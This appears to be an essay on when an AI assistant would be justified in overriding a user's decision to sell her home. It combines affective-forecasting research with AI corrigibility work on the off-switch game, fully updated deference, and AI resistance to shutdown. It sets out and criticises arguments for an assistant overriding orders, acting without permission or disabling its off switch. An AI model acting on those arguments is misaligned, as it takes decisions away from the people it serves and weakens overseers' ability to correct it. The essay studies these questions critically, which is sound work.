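People also overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) calls this *projection bias*. In one experiment, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered office workers a snack to arrive a week later, in the late afternoon, when they would probably be hungry. Of those who chose while hungry, 78% picked something unhealthy, such as crisps or chocolate, over fruit, compared with 56% of those who chose just after lunch. Although both groups were choosing for the same time of day, those who had just eaten chose as if they would still be full.

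Loewenstein and his coauthors model a person's forecast as a mixture:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value given future tastes + α × value given present tastes

Here α runs from 0, for someone who predicts perfectly, to 1, for someone who assumes that nothing will change. Suppose Ana visits the coast in August, when she would rate living there 9 out of 10. In February she would rate it 4. If α is 0.4, she will forecast 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6 for February. If staying at home in February is worth 5, she will wrongly expect to prefer the coast. An assistant doesn't share her August mood, so it could correct for this error by checking when she made the forecast. It would still need some evidence about Ana's own α, which may be lower because she has lived through 58 Februaries.

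### Is it partly the questions?

In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues argued that the way researchers worded their questions had made people look worse at predicting their feelings than they are. In a typical study, researchers tell people to imagine that a candidate has won and ask how happy they will feel "in general". After the election, the researchers ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning politics. People may take the first question to mean "how will you feel when you think about the result?" If so, the researchers are comparing answers to two different questions.

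Levine and her coauthors surveyed 394 students before and after Barack Obama beat John McCain in 2008. When asked the usual general question about their feelings after the election, McCain's supporters were much happier than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations. When asked how they felt about Obama's victory, the gap was only 0.05 standard deviations. The correlation between forecasts and later feelings was 0.30 with the general question and 0.89 with the specific one. (Some of the 0.89 reflects party loyalty, since knowing which candidate a student supported would have been enough to predict a good part of how they felt about the result.) In a follow-up, 75% of students who answered the general forecasting question said they took it to be about moments when the election came to mind.

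In a pooled analysis of 84 earlier studies, people overestimated how strongly they would feel after an event by 0.80 standard deviations when researchers waited and then asked how they felt in general. The overestimate was 0.37 when researchers waited and asked about the event itself, and roughly zero when they asked about the event immediately.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the review had left out contrary studies, sorted others badly, combined conditions meant to have opposite effects and miscoded some results. Levine, Lench and colleagues reported in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) that Wilson and Gilbert's corrections raised the 0.37 average to 0.53 and the near-zero average to as much as 0.50. Each of those categories contained only seven studies, so a few disputed codings could change the averages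 a lot. When Levine's team left out the studies designed to reduce the bias, there was still a gap between general questions asked after a delay and the rest.

The same reply also reports a new experiment, which is more informative than the argument about coding. It repeated one of the 1998 studies, in which people read an article about a child's death. People who saw only a summary predicted how bad the article would make them feel, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which wasn't reliably different. Readers who watched a neutral two-minute video between reading and rating averaged 2.93. So the critics reproduced the original effect, and their results suggest that people knew roughly how bad the article would make them feel but not how quickly a distraction would help.

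Later work is mostly consistent with this. Dore (2016) used a ten-year study of Americans' memories of the September 11 attacks and found that people had predicted quite accurately how they would feel about the attacks years later. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a research funding database, Lench and Levine found in preliminary work that people overestimate how often and how long they will feel an emotion, and slightly underestimate how strongly.

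It therefore matters what Ana's assistant asks her. People may predict rather well how they will feel about having moved, but they tend to be wrong about what an ordinary Tuesday in February will be like, and most of Ana's days on the coast would be ordinary.

### Regret is easier to avoid than it looks

The assistant's 80% is a forecast of regret, and people seem to misjudge regret too. In *Looking forward to looking backward* (2004), Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues asked subway riders how they would feel if they missed a train narrowly or by a wide margin. The riders expected to feel much more regret and self-blame after a near miss. But passengers who had actually missed their train narrowly reported no more regret than those who had missed it by a lot. The paper's explanation is that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realize.

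The study gives an assistant a reason for caution, although missing a train is very different from selling a house and the study measured regret within minutes. If the assistant overrides Ana to spare her regret, that regret might have been fairly mild. And if it learned about regret from people saying "I'd never forgive myself", its forecast may exaggerate in the same way.

The finding can also give the assistant a reason to question the sale. Suppose Ana is selling mainly because she thinks she would always regret not having tried. That regret might be smaller than she imagines too, and she would be giving up her home to avoid it.

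If someone stops minding something, that is poor evidence that it was all right to do it to them. If Ana would get used to a lonely house, she would probably also get used to having lost the buyer because her assistant let Friday pass. An assistant that judged its actions only by how she felt later could use this to excuse almost any override. A bicycle thief could make the same excuse by predicting that the owner will be over it by spring.

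### From a bad forecast to an override

The case for overriding Ana in the third version could go like this:

1. People often misjudge how they will feel after a choice.
2. These errors lead them to choose options that leave them feeling worse than an available alternative would.
3. The assistant predicts Ana's feelings more accurately than she does.
4. The option that will leave Ana feeling best is the best one for her.
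5. If the assistant knows better than Ana which option is best for her, it should bring that option about, whatever she has ordered.

So the assistant should let the offer lapse.

The first premise is true of people's general mood some time after an event, as even Levine's team accepts. It is less certain for feelings about the event itself. People also predict very accurately whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, according to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*.

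The second premise doesn't follow from the first. If Ana expects one restaurant to be a 9 and another a 7, and they turn out to be a 7 and a 5, she overestimated both but still picked the better one. The assistant professors expected tenure to make a difference of 2.48 points in the first five years. The reported difference was 0.53 points, but it was in the direction they expected.

Exaggeration can cause bad choices when the better option also has drawbacks. Say moving to the coast would improve Ana's life by *g* points, before subtracting *c* points for the money, effort and lost company. She judges *c* correctly but expects the improvement to be *k* times as large as it would be. She should move if *g* is greater than *c*, but she will move if *kg* is greater than *c*, so she makes a mistake only when *c* is between *g* and *kg*. If *g* is 1 and *k* is 3, she chooses wrongly when *c*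 is 2, but not when it is 0.5 or 4. The same reasoning applies to avoiding losses. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues suggest in *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error* that losses hurt less than people expect because people rationalize them. Someone who turns down a good bet because they overestimate that pain may give up money needlessly.

The poster experiment and projection bias show that people can also rank their options wrongly. So the second premise is true of some choices, and the assistant needs evidence that Ana's choice is one of them. An 80% chance of regret if she moves isn't enough, because it leaves out her chance of regret if she stays. If 85% of people like Ana who stay later wish they had moved, then regret, if it counts at all, is a slight reason for her to move to the coast.

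The closest evidence for the third premise comes from *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009), in which women at a university predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Time magazine, some first saw the man's photograph and a short profile, while others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. The women who saw the rating predicted more accurately. Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) summarized the finding as advice to ask a total stranger.

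This is encouraging for an assistant with records of thousands of people who moved to the coast. But the women made the better forecasts themselves, once they had better information. The second woman had also met the same man, whereas the assistant has no record of Ana living in that house. Ana may not give such records much weight, since participants in the study wrongly believed that the photograph and profile would be more useful than the other woman's report. If so, she might only need a reason to take the number seriously, and the assistant would not have to act for her.

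It still seems to be an open question whether an AI system predicts a person's later feelings better than that person does. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of emotional material with people's. Neither that paper nor the studies of digital twins compared a system's forecast of someone's later feelings with the person's own. The third premise may well become true, but for now it is a guess about Ana's assistant.

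The fourth premise leaves out everything people want besides feeling good. A woman who moves home to nurse her dying father may forecast a miserable year, be right, and go anyway. In the third version, Ana expects to be happy on the coast, so evidence that she won't be should matter to her. But happiness may be only one of her reasons. The assistant could ask whether she would still go if she knew she would be lonely. If she says yes, correcting her forecast wouldn't change her decision, and her case becomes the fourth version.

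The fifth premise is about authority, and no experiment with posters or speed dates could establish it. But the research does suggest a gentler option than overriding Ana's stated view. Levine and her coauthors describe a study in which football fans wrote out how they would spend the days after a big game, and then made less extreme forecasts of how they would feel. Ana could write out a week in February, hour by hour. If she still expected to be happy, the assistant would have less reason to think she was making a simple mistake.

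### Which Ana should judge?

The move may also change what Ana cares about, which is a further problem for the fourth premise. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change their preferences. Her best-known example is having a first child. Someone without children can't fully know what having one would be like for her. If she has one, she will probably judge the decision as a parent who loves that particular child, so if she is glad, her gladness will be partly a result of the choice.

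Ana's values could similarly change whichever way she goes. Suppose a year on the coast would make her love quiet and find her old street unbearable, while another year at home would bring her closer to her neighbors and make the coast look bleak. Either way, she would say she had chosen well. An assistant that aimed only at her later approval could pick whichever option it liked and cite her approval as proof. Regret wouldn't prove the choice wrong either, because loneliness on the coast might make her value company more than she ever has. She would still be unhappy, though, and the assistant shouldn't ignore that just because her values had changed.

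Paul's argument is weaker for Ana than for a first-time parent. Ana has spent summers on the islands and has missed people before, so she can imagine much of what is coming. Paul also worries that someone who chooses purely from statistics about other people is no longer really making the choice as herself. That seems too strong if it means ignoring the statistics, since Ana can consider what happened to other people who moved and still decide what she is willing to risk.

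Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, proposes a way to handle such conflicts in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves a little like members of a group, and gives each one's values some weight. Suppose present Ana rates life on the coast 8 and staying 5. If she moves, the Ana of next year will rate life on the coast 4. If she stays, the Ana of next year will rate staying 6. Leaving her past selves aside, let *w* be the weight on present Ana and 1 − *w* the weight on next year's. Then

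value of moving = 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*)

value of staying = 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*)

With equal weights, moving scores 6 and staying scores 5.5. If present Ana gets a quarter of the weight, staying scores 5.75 and moving scores 5. The two score the same when *w* is 0.4.

A better forecast would make the 4 and the 6 more reliable, but the assistant couldn't use it to determine what *w* should be. Ana shouldn't set *w* at 1, because next year's Ana will have to live with the result and can't object on Monday. But people differ widely in how much present comfort they give up for their later selves, and we don't usually think someone else should decide that for them. If the assistant accepts all four ratings and still keeps her at home, it has decided to give what she wants now a weight of less than 40%.

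## When does acting on a prediction beat obeying an order?

Suppose Ana's assistant has a single standard for what is good for her, including how to weigh her present wishes against her later ones. Both she and the assistant may still be unsure which option meets it. Computer scientists have used simple games between a human and a robot to work out when the machine should act on its own prediction and when it should let the person decide. In most of these games, the robot defers because it can learn from the human's choice. A robot that already predicts well has less to learn, so it has less reason to defer.

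### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering a single action, which is worth some amount *U* to the human. *U* may be positive or negative. The human knows which, while the robot has only a probability distribution over *U*, but it wants whatever is best for her. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

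- act at once, so that she has no chance to stop it
- tell her what it would like to do, then wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

Suppose the human is rational, meaning she allows the action exactly when it is good for her. If the robot waits for her decision, good actions go ahead and bad ones don't. If it acts at once, the bad ones go ahead too. If it switches itself off, it prevents the good ones as well as the bad. So waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. This holds even for a robot that is 99% sure its action is good, because waiting does no harm and lets her block the action in the 1% of cases where it is bad.

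If the robot is certain of *U*, it has nothing to gain by waiting, and it will lose something if the human might choose wrongly. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows that it should drive there safely, and a toddler can't tell when switching it off would help, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

In Ana's case, let the action be turning down the offer for her house. The assistant can act at once by quietly letting Friday pass. It can tell Ana that it would rather turn the offer down, and let her decide. Or it can drop the idea and sell as ordered, which counts as 0. Say turning the offer down is worth +10 to her with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and Ana wrongly allows or blocks it with probability *e*. Then

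acting at once = 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

waiting = 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*

Waiting is better than acting as long as *e* is below 1 − *p*, the chance that the assistant is wrong if it acts. The decision should therefore be left to whoever is less likely to get it wrong.

| Chance that turning the offer down is good for Ana | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if Ana errs 20% of the time | Error rate the assistant tolerates |
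|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 5 | 30% |
| 80% | 6 | 6 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 7.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 7.9 | 1% |

If Ana is wrong one time in five, she gets to decide when the assistant is 70% sure, but not when it is 95% sure, even though her judgment is the same in both cases.

The rule changes if one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose wrongly turning the offer down would lose Ana 40 points, because no buyer will ever offer as much again. An assistant that is 95% sure would then defer to her if she errs up to about 17% of the time, instead of 5%. The assistant has less reason to defer if asking Ana interrupts her. If the interruption loses her one point under the original payoffs, an assistant that is 95% sure won't consult her even if she never errs, since waiting would be worth 8.5 points and acting is worth 9.

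### What counts as Ana's mistake?

A fixed error rate is a crude model of a person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses a similar model, in which the human is rational only with some probability. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that the irrational human in this model deliberately picks whatever is worst for her, which real people don't do.

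Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors instead consider a *noisily rational* human, who errs more often when less is at stake. She allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more errors. If β is 5, she wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 12% of the time, and one worth 2 about 40% of the time. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that

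advantage of waiting = σ² × (how strongly her choice responds to *U*) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if her corrections were random. If her choices didn't depend on *U*, only the second term would remain, and the robot would have no reason to keep its off switch.

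Designers can't solve this by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In the paper's simulations, the extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

The assistant also has to estimate Ana's error rate, *e*. Benavoli and colleagues show that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the robot, because she may pick one today and the other next month. Perhaps Ana can't rank the coast against the street where she has lived for thirty years. If the assistant counted her wavering as error, it would overestimate *e* and so give itself more reason to override her.

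The settled choice, in which Ana accepts the risk of regret, is harder still. She is probably making a mistake if the assistant's standard is avoiding regret, but not if the standard is what she endorses after hearing the evidence. The value of *e* therefore depends on the standard, which the game takes as given.

### A robot that learns from orders

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives orders over many rounds. In each round the human orders one of several actions, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, as a hotel's value might depend on quiet, price and distance from the station. The human knows the weights, though she sometimes orders something other than the best action. The robot has to infer them from her orders. Milli and her coauthors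 define the robot's *autonomy advantage* as

expected value of what the robot does − expected value of what the human ordered

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot can only do better by sometimes disobeying. The paper proves three main results.

1. The best possible robot acts on its average estimate of the weights, given all the orders so far. Its autonomy advantage is never negative.
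2. If a robot's estimate converges on the true weights, its advantage approaches the maximum possible. By then it follows an order only when the order is the best one.
3. The best possible robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational.

Acting on a prediction can beat obeying an order for much the same reason that Goldberg's formulas beat the clinicians they copied, which is that the formulas left out the clinicians' random errors. If Ana asks for a quiet hotel on nine trips and one above a nightclub on the tenth, her first nine orders are evidence that the tenth is a mistake.

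In simulations with 10 possible actions and 10 features, the robot soon earned more reward than it would have by always obeying, and it obeyed less as it learned. The more often the human erred, the more the robot could eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it took to reach that gain, because her orders were worse evidence of what she wanted.

All of this assumes that the robot knows which features matter. Maybe Ana booked the room above the nightclub because her niece is getting married there. If the assistant's model covers only quiet, price and distance, no amount of data about her past bookings will reveal the wedding. When Milli and her coauthors removed features from the robot's model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot became more obedient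 and still eventually reached the maximum advantage. So a designer who isn't sure what people care about should give the assistant too many features rather than too few.

The proposed remedy is a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while testing its model. For each order, it works out which weights on the model's features would best explain that order alone, then checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the same action. If the model has the right features, almost any order makes sense under some set of weights, so the robot should nearly always pass this check. If it often fails, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the robot's results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

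The remedy works better for booking hotels than for selling a home, because Ana will never give ten orders to sell hers. A model that has passed the test on her travel bookings may still leave out things that matter to her about moving, such as being near her brother.

Models of behavior can also be wrong in other ways. Milli and her coauthors found that one simple method of estimating the weights led to the same actions even if the robot was wrong about how often the human errs. But that result assumes that the human is noisily rational, which people aren't exactly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines a wider range of errors in the models used to infer what people want from what they do. It finds that these inferences are highly sensitive to many plausible errors, and argues that no realistic model of human behavior will be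 free of them. Milli and her coauthors conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

### 95% against 90%

Suppose the assistant really has become more accurate than Ana. On choices between two options it is right 95% of the time, she is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 such choices we would expect:

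| | Ana right | Ana wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 855 | 95 |
| Assistant wrong | 45 | 5 |

The assistant and Ana disagree in 140 cases, or 14%. The assistant is right in 95 of these, about 68%, although it is 95% accurate overall. An override makes a difference only when they disagree, so 68% is the relevant accuracy for deciding whether to override her.

Still, 68% is more than half, so an assistant that always overrode Ana when they disagreed would correct more of her mistakes (95) than it would spoil good choices (45). Correlated errors wouldn't reverse this, because the difference between those two numbers always equals the difference in overall accuracy, which here is 50 in 1,000. Whoever is more accurate overall is therefore also right in most of the disagreements. If the only reason to defer to Ana were that she is usually right, the assistant should stop deferring once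 it became more accurate than she is.

Deference therefore has to depend on something else as well, perhaps the kind of disagreement. Suppose 100 of the 140 disagreements are about facts, such as flood risk, and the assistant is right in 80 of them. The other 40 are about what Ana cares about, and the assistant is right in only 15 of those. It is still right in 95 cases overall, but it would do better to defer to Ana about what she cares about.

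If spoiling a good choice is more than about 2.1 times (95 divided by 45) as bad as leaving a mistake alone, the assistant should defer in all 140 cases. A ratio that high seems plausible for decisions where a person can reverse her own mistake but can't recover an option that the assistant closed off without telling her.

The assistant can also tell Ana that it disagrees, and why. If this led her to correct 70 of her 95 mistakes and abandon 10 of her 45 good choices, she would be wrong in 35 of the 140 cases. The assistant would be wrong in 45 if it overrode her every time. These numbers are made up, but they show that a less accurate person with a good adviser can be right more often than the adviser.

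The claim that the assistant is right 95% of the time also needs evidence. If the figure comes from the assistant's own model, errors in the model can make the figure wrong too. Overriding people also makes the figure harder to check, because if Ana never moves to the coast, nobody finds out whether she would have liked it. And the decision may be hers to make, even if the assistant would choose better.

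### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. Ana may not, because the assistant may have read a survey of the house that she hasn't opened. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player private information and finds that a robot may do best by sometimes acting without permission, even when it shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational.

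In their example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that is either old or modern, and only it knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
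| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without saying what kind of code it has, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff of running the code is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. Their overall average is then 1 point. If the assistant instead runs old code immediately and asks only about modern code, the human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the overall average rises to 7/4 because old code also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth 3.

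The assistant could fix this by saying, "This is modern code." The human could then make the right decision in every case, for an average of 2 points. Garber and colleagues prove in general that if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. But if it can share only part of what it has observed, adding one more message to those it can send makes it defer less often in some games.

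The same theorem also applies with the roles reversed. If the human can tell the assistant everything she has observed, then never deferring is among the best policies. So if Ana and her assistant could tell each other everything, letting her decide and letting the assistant decide would be equally good under the theorem. The result also assumes that whoever makes the final choice is rational. If Ana might err after hearing everything and the assistant wouldn't, that favors letting the assistant decide.

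Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a case in which the human can stop a harmful action but sees no reason to. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way. The grab would lose the operator 840 points on average, whereas the same grab from a sound shelf would earn 430. She can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. By her estimate, the grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points, so she would allow it even if the robot asked. Asking carries a 100-point penalty, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the shelf collapses.

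If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator knows from the question alone to stop. In Tong's example this convention is worth 96 points on average, even after the deduction for asking. The same should be true of Ana's assistant. If it asks "are you sure?" about every purchase, she will learn to click yes, and she may do so even when it is asking because it has read the flood report. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses the related problem of how to ration human oversight when people can't check everything.

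### An assistant that has learned enough

An AI that defers to its principal only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned enough about them. This problem, which Garber's theorem points to, is called *fully updated deference*. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised it as an objection to relying on uncertainty for safety. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors had already noted a version of it. In their game, the human's decision about the off switch is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot has other sources, as Ana's assistant does with years of her messages and bank records, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide.

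Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is unsure whether humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI can infer that blue paperclips were wrong, but it still doesn't know which of the other two is right. Letting the humans switch it off and carry on without it may then look better than guessing. But the AI could instead stay on, find out which one they want, and make that. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist the off switch while it is still uncertain.

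This would be harmless if the AI ended up with the right answer. In the example, humans don't want a universe full of paperclips or staples in any color, but the AI never considered that. Ana's assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose she wants adventure, but the assistant considers only two explanations of her behavior, that she wants comfort or that she wants to save money, and gives each a 50% chance. If each of three observations is four times as likely under comfort as under saving, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, and the assistant is 98.5% sure that she wants comfort. No amount of evidence can raise the probability of adventure, because it started at zero. If the assistant is equally sure that the move would be bad for her, the earlier rule tells it to defer only if Ana's error rate is below 1.5%, so it will probably treat her protests as mistakes.

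Stuart Russell, who co-invented the off-switch game, replied that an AI should never be certain of something false in this way, because its designers should give it a starting range of possibilities that doesn't rule out the truth. While it is unsure, it will act cautiously and ask permission. He argued that even if it settles on something 0.1% different from what people want, they would probably still be far better off than without it. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it no longer expects to learn anything worth the effort, which may be long before it is certain. He also thinks that by then, any learning rule people currently know how to write down would have settled on something far from human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the AI can end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

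Some alignment researchers reply that fully updated deference is a symptom of other faults, not a separate problem. If the assistant started with a reasonable range of possibilities and learned well, it is probably right when it concludes that stopping it would be bad for Ana. If it is wrong, the fault lies in its starting assumptions, or in training that rewarded effective action more than accurate beliefs. But people want an off switch because they doubt they can get the starting assumptions right. If uncertainty keeps an assistant correctable only when those assumptions are right, uncertainty can't serve as a backup for when they are wrong. It may still help while assistants have much left to learn.

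The concern about starting assumptions has some formal support. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) changes the setup so that the AI can be wrong about what the human wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that an AI with a wrong starting belief about the human's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework that researchers designed to prevent this. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI might not value learning, and that one that does might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

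### Discounting one's own confidence

People sometimes distrust a conclusion because similar conclusions have often been wrong. Someone who feels sure of finishing a project in a week may allow three, because the last few projects all overran. One proposal is to have an AI reason the same way when it concludes that it should override someone.

The AI would simulate itself working for many principals whose wishes it knows because it made them up. In each simulation, the simulated AI infers those wishes from the principal's behavior. The real AI then counts how often the simulated one becomes confident enough to override the principal, and how often it is right. Suppose that among 1,000 simulated principals, the simulated AI becomes 95% sure in 200 cases that it should override, but is right in only 140 of them. The real AI should then treat its own 95% as 70%. By the earlier rule, it would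 now tolerate an error rate of up to 30% from Ana instead of 5%, so it would defer to her if she errs one time in five.

This is more useful than telling the assistant to be humble, because it gives a number for how humble to be. But the simulated people may have the same gaps as the assistant's model. If the model leaves out the desire for adventure, none of the simulated people will have it, and the assistant will look better in the simulations than it is. The assistant also has to decide which past or simulated cases are similar enough to the present one to count.

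Real cases would be better evidence. An assistant could collect them without overriding anyone by recording its forecasts while it obeys and comparing them with how people later feel. This would be a longer version of Milli's trial period that tests forecasts against people's experience as well as their orders. But if the record showed that the assistant's 95% forecasts were right 95% of the time, the discount on its confidence would disappear, and so would the extra deference. The method makes an assistant defer when it should doubt its forecasts, but it does not guarantee deference in every case.

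### Putting deference first

Designers could instead build deference in directly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five objectives in strict order of priority:

1. Propose actions and wait for the human's approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid actions that permanently remove options.
5. Do the task well.

The AI adds up its weighted scores on the five objectives, and the weights are set so that no success at the task can make up for acting without approval. For example, if the task is worth between −10 and +10 points, weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions (assuming the largest possible penalty for irreversible actions). Acting without approval lowers the first score from +1 to −1, so the AI loses 2 × 43 = 86 points. It could gain at most 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for caution and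 20 for the task, a total of 85. It can't gain anything on the second objective, because waiting already gets the best possible score there.

Whether the assistant is 70% or 99.9% sure that Ana should stay, it asks her, because its confidence isn't part of this comparison. Nayebi proves that this holds whatever private information each side has, and even if the human sometimes errs. That includes the cases where Garber's assistants would act alone. The AI also loses points for switching itself off, so the assistant can't get around the rule by doing nothing and letting Friday pass.

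Benavoli and colleagues similarly propose ranking shutdown instructions so far above other tasks that no finite gain could compensate for ignoring one. The AI researcher Max Harms goes further and proposes an AI that doesn't optimize for its principal's known wishes at all.

Nayebi's guarantee depends on the AI having these objectives. Developers would have to train it to measure each one, and the measurements would contain errors. He shows that the chance of a violation grows in proportion to these errors and shrinks as the gaps between the weights widen. In the example above, the gap is a single point, so even a small error could lead the assistant to act without asking, and a designer would want a much larger weight on deference.

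The design also doesn't guarantee that people will be better off. Nayebi proves that an AI can be fully corrigible and still do harm on average, or do good on average without being corrigible. To show that his AI would benefit people, he has to assume that switching it off does no harm on average and that the human is vigilant, meaning she stops any action that her information suggests is worse than stopping. Ana may not be vigilant. In the earlier example, if she errs 20% of the time and the assistant is 95% sure, asking her is worth 7.5 points and acting without asking is worth 9. A designer who ranks deference first therefore needs a reason to give up 1.5 points, either that the 95% could be wrong or that the choice belongs to Ana.

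## Whose judgment should govern when the assistant's is better?

Suppose the assistant has checked its forecasts against how thousands of people later felt, and it predicts Ana's life better than she does. The remaining reason to obey her is that the choice is hers. Philosophers have long argued about that reason, mostly with doctors and governments in mind. The hardest case is a settled choice, where Ana has heard the forecast, understands it and still tells the assistant to sell.

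### Mill's two reasons

In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, the legal philosopher Feinberg (1983) separates two arguments that Mill gave in *On Liberty* (1859) for letting adults run their own lives. One is that they know their own interests best. Mill thought that the most ordinary person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about their own feelings and circumstances, so outsiders who interfere will probably get it wrong. The other is that choosing is good for people because judgment, like a muscle, improves with use, and people can't exercise it unless they are free to make some foolish choices.

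Mill argued that people should make their own decisions partly because they know their own interests best, and a superhuman forecaster removes most of that argument. He also thought that people care more about their own welfare than anyone else does, and a better forecaster doesn't change that. For example, a company that earns a commission on house sales could build a very accurate assistant and use it to earn more commissions.

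The argument from exercise still holds, but it protects Ana less than it seems to. She is 58 and has been making decisions for forty years, so one failed house sale won't weaken her judgment. If the assistant overruled her only twice in her life, she would still get nearly all the practice she would have had otherwise. The argument is stronger against an assistant that overrules people every week. Practice is also a benefit, so in principle the assistant can forecast how much she needs and weigh it against a lonely winter. Feinberg agrees with Mill that people always lose something when others forcibly replace their choice, but he denies that Mill could show that this loss is always greater than the harm prevented.

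So it matters whether Ana's right to decide is just one more thing that is good for her. Feinberg describes four views of how a person's right relates to their good, and a superhuman assistant pulls them apart:

- *The right depends on the good.* Ana may decide only because, and only as far as, deciding benefits her. An assistant that knows the sale will harm her overall can stop it.
- *The right and the good always coincide.* Interference always does more harm than it prevents, so the assistant should sell. Nobody has shown that this is true.
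- *The right and the good both count, and neither has priority.* The assistant should weigh them, and may stop the sale if the forecast is bad enough.
- *The right is basic.* Ana may decide even where her decision will harm her, so the assistant should sell.

Feinberg prefers the view that the right is basic. He calls it personal sovereignty and models it on the sovereignty of nations. Peru has the right to govern its territory even if a neighbor would govern it better. A person's territory includes their body, privacy and property. It also includes at least the decisions that shape a life, such as what work to do and whom to marry, as long as those decisions mainly affect that person. Ana's territory therefore includes her house and the decision about where she lives.

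### Could the assistant be an authority?

Joseph Raz's *The Problem of Authority* proposes a different test for when one person should follow another's judgment. Under his *service conception*, an authority is legitimate when people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. He makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

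Raz thinks that an authoritative directive replaces some of a person's own reasons instead of being added to them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains. For example, Ana has a reason not to drown, whether or not she is thinking about it. If a lifeguard who knows the currents orders her out of the water, she shouldn't weigh his order against how warm the water is.

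By this test, a superhuman assistant would have authority over much of Ana's life. If it chooses mortgages, boilers and surveyors better than she does, and she doesn't much care about choosing them herself, she should do what it tells her. But someone whose assistant picked a better husband than she would have may still have lost something more important than the improvement. Deciding to spend one's sixties by the sea seems more like choosing a husband in this respect.

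But Raz's exception depends on whether deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly, and that can change with the stakes. Deciding for herself may matter more to Ana than avoiding a dull winter. If the assistant foresaw ten years of misery, though, someone could accept Raz's whole account and still say that deciding correctly matters more. The exception can also leave Ana little to decide. If the assistant governs the mortgage, the survey, the timing and the list of houses, she still decides whether to live by the sea, but only among the options it has left her.

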